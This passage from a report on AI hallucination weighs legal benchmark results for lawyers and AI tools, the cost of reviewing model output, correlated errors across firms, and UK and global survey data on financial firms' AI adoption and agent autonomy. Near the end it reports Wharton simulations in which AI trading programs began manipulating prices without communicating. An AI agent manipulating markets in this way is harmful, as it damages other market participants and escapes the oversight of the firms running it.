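The most direct comparisons come from Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems. For its first legal report, in February 2025, law firms supplied more than 500 sample questions with model answers. Four AI tools and a group of average independent lawyers then answered the questions. The lawyers had two weeks and thought the work was an ordinary assignment from a client. Some questions came with documents of 100 to 900 pages.

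For most tasks, the score is the percentage of points in the model answer that a response covered, as judged by another AI model.

| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1 | 94.8 |
| Summarising documents | 50.3 | 77.2 |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7 | 77.8 |
| Extracting data | 71.1 | 75.1 |
| Building a chronology | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Marking up contracts | 79.7 | 65.0 |
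| Researching company filings | 70.1 | 55.2 |

The four-point difference in data extraction could easily be due to chance, and the average tool did slightly worse than the lawyers on that task. Only one tool was tested on company filings, after another was withdrawn.

The lawyers scored 50.3% for summaries because they left out about half the points in the model answers, not because half of what they wrote was false. This may be because they wrote more briefly. The tools left things out too. When asked for all the text about warranty disclaimers, every tool found at least one of the three relevant clauses, but none found all three.

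Vals AI's *VLAIR* legal research study followed in October 2025. It put 200 questions about American law to ChatGPT, three specialist products and lawyers from a US firm, who could use anything except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, citation quality 40% and presentation 10%.

The lawyers scored 69% overall and the AI products between 74% and 78%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT and the average specialist product both scored 80%. The specialist products averaged six points higher on citations, which suggests that a legal database helps more with finding good authority than with getting the answer right.

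The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, particularly where the answer depended on context or on weighing several sources. Fewer of their answers scored zero. Such answers take more work to fix, because a reviewer can complete a partly correct answer but has to start again on one that is wrong throughout. Some of the products' zeros were less harmful, because on seven occasions a product gave no answer for technical reasons.

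Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of nine points where they did better. These figures imply an overall gap of at least 21 points, but the overall scores differ by only five to nine. The company may have calculated the margins on a different basis, so the overall scores are safer to rely on.

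Both studies probably overstate how well AI products perform across the market, because vendors could withdraw before publication and those with poor results had the most reason to do so. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that key vendors were absent from the research study and that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one participant. However, the products date from 2025, and newer ones are likely to score higher.

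The studies are good evidence that unaided lawyers are not a safer source of routine legal answers than these tools. They are weaker evidence about hallucination, because the scores combine false statements with omissions and inadequate citations. A tool with an accuracy score of 80% also still makes many mistakes that a reviewer would need to catch.

### Reviewing people and reviewing models

In most firms, someone reviews a junior colleague's draft before it goes out. The formula for net gain has so far left out this cost. Calling it V₀ gives

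net gain = (T + V₀ + E₀) − (G + V + R + E)

In the earlier memo example, the lawyer wrote the memo herself and nobody reviewed it. Suppose instead that an associate writes it in eight hours, a partner spends two hours reviewing it, and the review cuts the time lost to remaining errors from two hours to one. The total is then 11 hours without the model and still 9.2 hours with it, provided that the partner's check of the model's draft replaces the old review. The saving rises from 0.8 hours to 1.8, if an hour of the partner's time counts the same as an hour of the associate's.

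People who defend the barrier argument can reply that human errors are easier to manage even when they are equally common.

Firms hold back partly because they are less familiar with a new tool than with their own staff. A partner who has worked with an associate for three years knows that she is careful with dates and weak on tax, and can check her work accordingly. The partner doesn't know a new tool's strengths and weaknesses, but a firm can learn them faster than it could learn a person's, by running the tool on several hundred old files and recording its errors.

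People in different firms tend to make different mistakes, whereas firms that use the same model can all make the same one. Suppose 100 banks each ask their own analyst to interpret a new reporting rule, and each analyst has a 5% chance of misreading it. If the analysts work independently, about five banks will file incorrect reports. If all 100 banks rely on one model with the same 5% chance of misreading the rule, there will usually be no incorrect reports, but one time in 20 every bank will get it wrong.

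The average number of errors is the same in both cases, so a single bank has little reason to care about the difference, but its supervisor does. Many firms depend on the same few suppliers. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators, and found that 76% of the financial firms used OpenAI's models. These firms will not all make identical errors, because they use different versions, instructions and documents. Shared errors can also be easier to correct, since a bank that discovers one can warn the others.

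The most convincing reply is that a person can explain herself. If a partner asks an associate why she relied on a case, she can say what she read and where she had doubts. A model will also explain its answer, but it writes the explanation afterwards, and the explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer. A log of the documents the model opened is better evidence, though it does not show how the model interpreted them.

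Whoever signs the work answers for it whether a person or a model produced it, so liability makes less difference than it first appears to. In the Cambridge survey, however, 18% of financial firms thought that primary responsibility for AI should rest with the regulated firm, compared with 38% of regulators.

These replies justify checking a model's work differently from a colleague's, at least until the firm has tested the tool, but not comparing the model with a lawyer who never makes mistakes.

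### How many regulated firms use AI

Many regulated firms use AI despite the risk of hallucination. The best evidence comes from finance, which supervisors survey regularly. The Bank of England ran the latest British survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), with the Financial Conduct Authority and published it in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the survey's 196 respondents use AI and that generative AI accounts for 56% of their AI systems.

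The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, made up 17% of uses. Foundation models are not quite the same category as generative AI, and different firms answered each survey, but a rise from 17% to 56% is too large to be only a change in definitions. Firms adopted these systems while courts and newspapers were reporting hallucinations almost every week.

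Reported adoption rates vary greatly depending on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an early 2025 survey that found only 21% of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI, compared with 16% of firms in the whole economy. Across the economy, larger firms were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to have adopted it, so the supervisors' much higher figure probably reflects a sample with more large firms.

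"Adoption" can also mean very little use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. This lack of effect is consistent with the barrier argument, if checking used up the savings, but equally consistent with most firms having barely started. The executives did expect a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

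### What firms say holds them back

The Cambridge survey asked separately about risks and about obstacles to adoption, and hallucination ranked very differently in the two lists.

| Financial firms' biggest risks | Share | Financial firms' biggest obstacles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and protection | 74% | AI and machine-learning talent | 41% |
| Hallucinations and unreliable outputs | 70% | Data availability and quality | 40% |
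| Loss of human oversight | 55% | Money and other resources | 29% |
| AI-driven cyber threats | 50% | Technology and infrastructure | 28% |
| Cyber and operational resilience | 46% | Measuring impact and return | 24% |

The sixth obstacle was the regulatory and legal environment, at 23%. Hallucination is not among the six, but the researchers published only the most common answers, and accuracy may not have been an option.

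Firms evidently use generative AI despite worrying about hallucination. In the same survey, 71% of the financial firms were adopting it. If roughly the same firms answered both questions, at least 41% were adopting it while naming hallucination as a risk. The accounting firm EY is an example, since Shoeibi and colleagues offer their warnings about hallucination as guidance for expanding generative AI into complex, high-value work.

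Confidentiality ranks slightly above accuracy among the risks, as it did in Britain two years earlier. Lewis Silkin (2024), a law firm, notes that data protection was the largest regulatory constraint in the 2024 supervisors' survey and that four of the five biggest risks concerned data. The largest non-regulatory constraint was the safety, security and robustness of the models, ahead of a shortage of skills. Robustness covers unreliable answers, among other faults, so inaccuracy was part of what held firms back.

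Some of the other obstacles may also reflect how expensive it is to check a model's work. A bank that can't find enough AI specialists has fewer people who can test a model. In the 2026 British survey, 34% of firms cited limited transparency as a constraint on using outside suppliers' AI, and a firm that can't see how a system works has more trouble predicting where it will fail. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same survey, adds that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these systems, while 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms found it hard to measure AI's value, so many could not say whether checking costs more than the model saves.

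Some obstacles are unrelated to hallucination. A bank that may not send customer records to an outside company would face the same restriction even if the model never made an error. In Britain, the most common constraint on suppliers' AI was information security and operational resilience, cited by 40% of firms.

Firms disagree about whether they need clearer rules. In the Cambridge survey, 69% of financial firms made clearer regulatory guidance a top priority. But FIN.'s *BoE publishes summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that banks and insurers told the Bank of England they saw no need for more detailed guidance or rules. Those firms already work under detailed supervision and were speaking to their supervisor, so they may have been less likely to ask for more.

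All these surveys are also limited as evidence about barriers. A manager can name several obstacles without knowing which one was decisive, and most respondents are firms that already use AI. The overall rankings therefore do not show what stopped the other 14% of British firms.

### Which tasks firms hand over

How firms use AI is better evidence of why they hold back than the reasons they give. If the effort of checking AI output matters to them, firms should be using AI most where errors are easy to find or do little harm.

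In the Cambridge survey, four of the five most common uses of AI were internal: automating processes (79% of firms had at least a pilot), visualising data (75%), writing software (75%) and managing data and knowledge (69%). Writing software was the most mature use, with 42% of firms reporting full deployment. Tests and compilers make many coding errors easy to find, although the Cambridge researchers warn that firms now produce too much AI-written code for people to review by hand.

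An answer from a company's internal knowledge database may take as long to check as an answer to a customer, but a colleague is more likely than a customer to notice a mistake, and the firm doesn't have to report it to a regulator. Firms may therefore choose internal tasks because mistakes do less harm there, rather than because the work is quicker to check.

The main exception is customer support, where 74% of the firms had at least a pilot. This category can include tools that suggest a reply for an employee to approve, as well as chatbots that answer customers directly. The British survey used a narrower category, AI agents for automated communication with customers. It found that 16% of firms used them, and 34% either used them or planned to.

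In the same survey, 80% of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed agents, but mostly limited them to supporting decisions that people make.

| Use of AI agents in UK finance | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting people's decisions | 80% |
| Acting within fixed rules | 46% |
| Acting alone, with human approval for some steps | 22% |
| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% |

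No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for any of the most sensitive actions, such as making payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers. According to the Chinese report, which cites the *Financial Times*, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself.

This pattern fits a weaker version of the barrier argument, in which firms let a model draft and advise but keep a person in charge of the final step. Hallucination is only one possible reason for keeping a person in charge. British firms said their greatest concern about AI's effect on the financial system as a whole was that it could amplify cyber risk. In market simulations by Wharton researchers, trading programs began manipulating prices without communicating with one another. Even if such programs tracked every price correctly and never hallucinated,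 a bank would still have good reason to supervise their trading.
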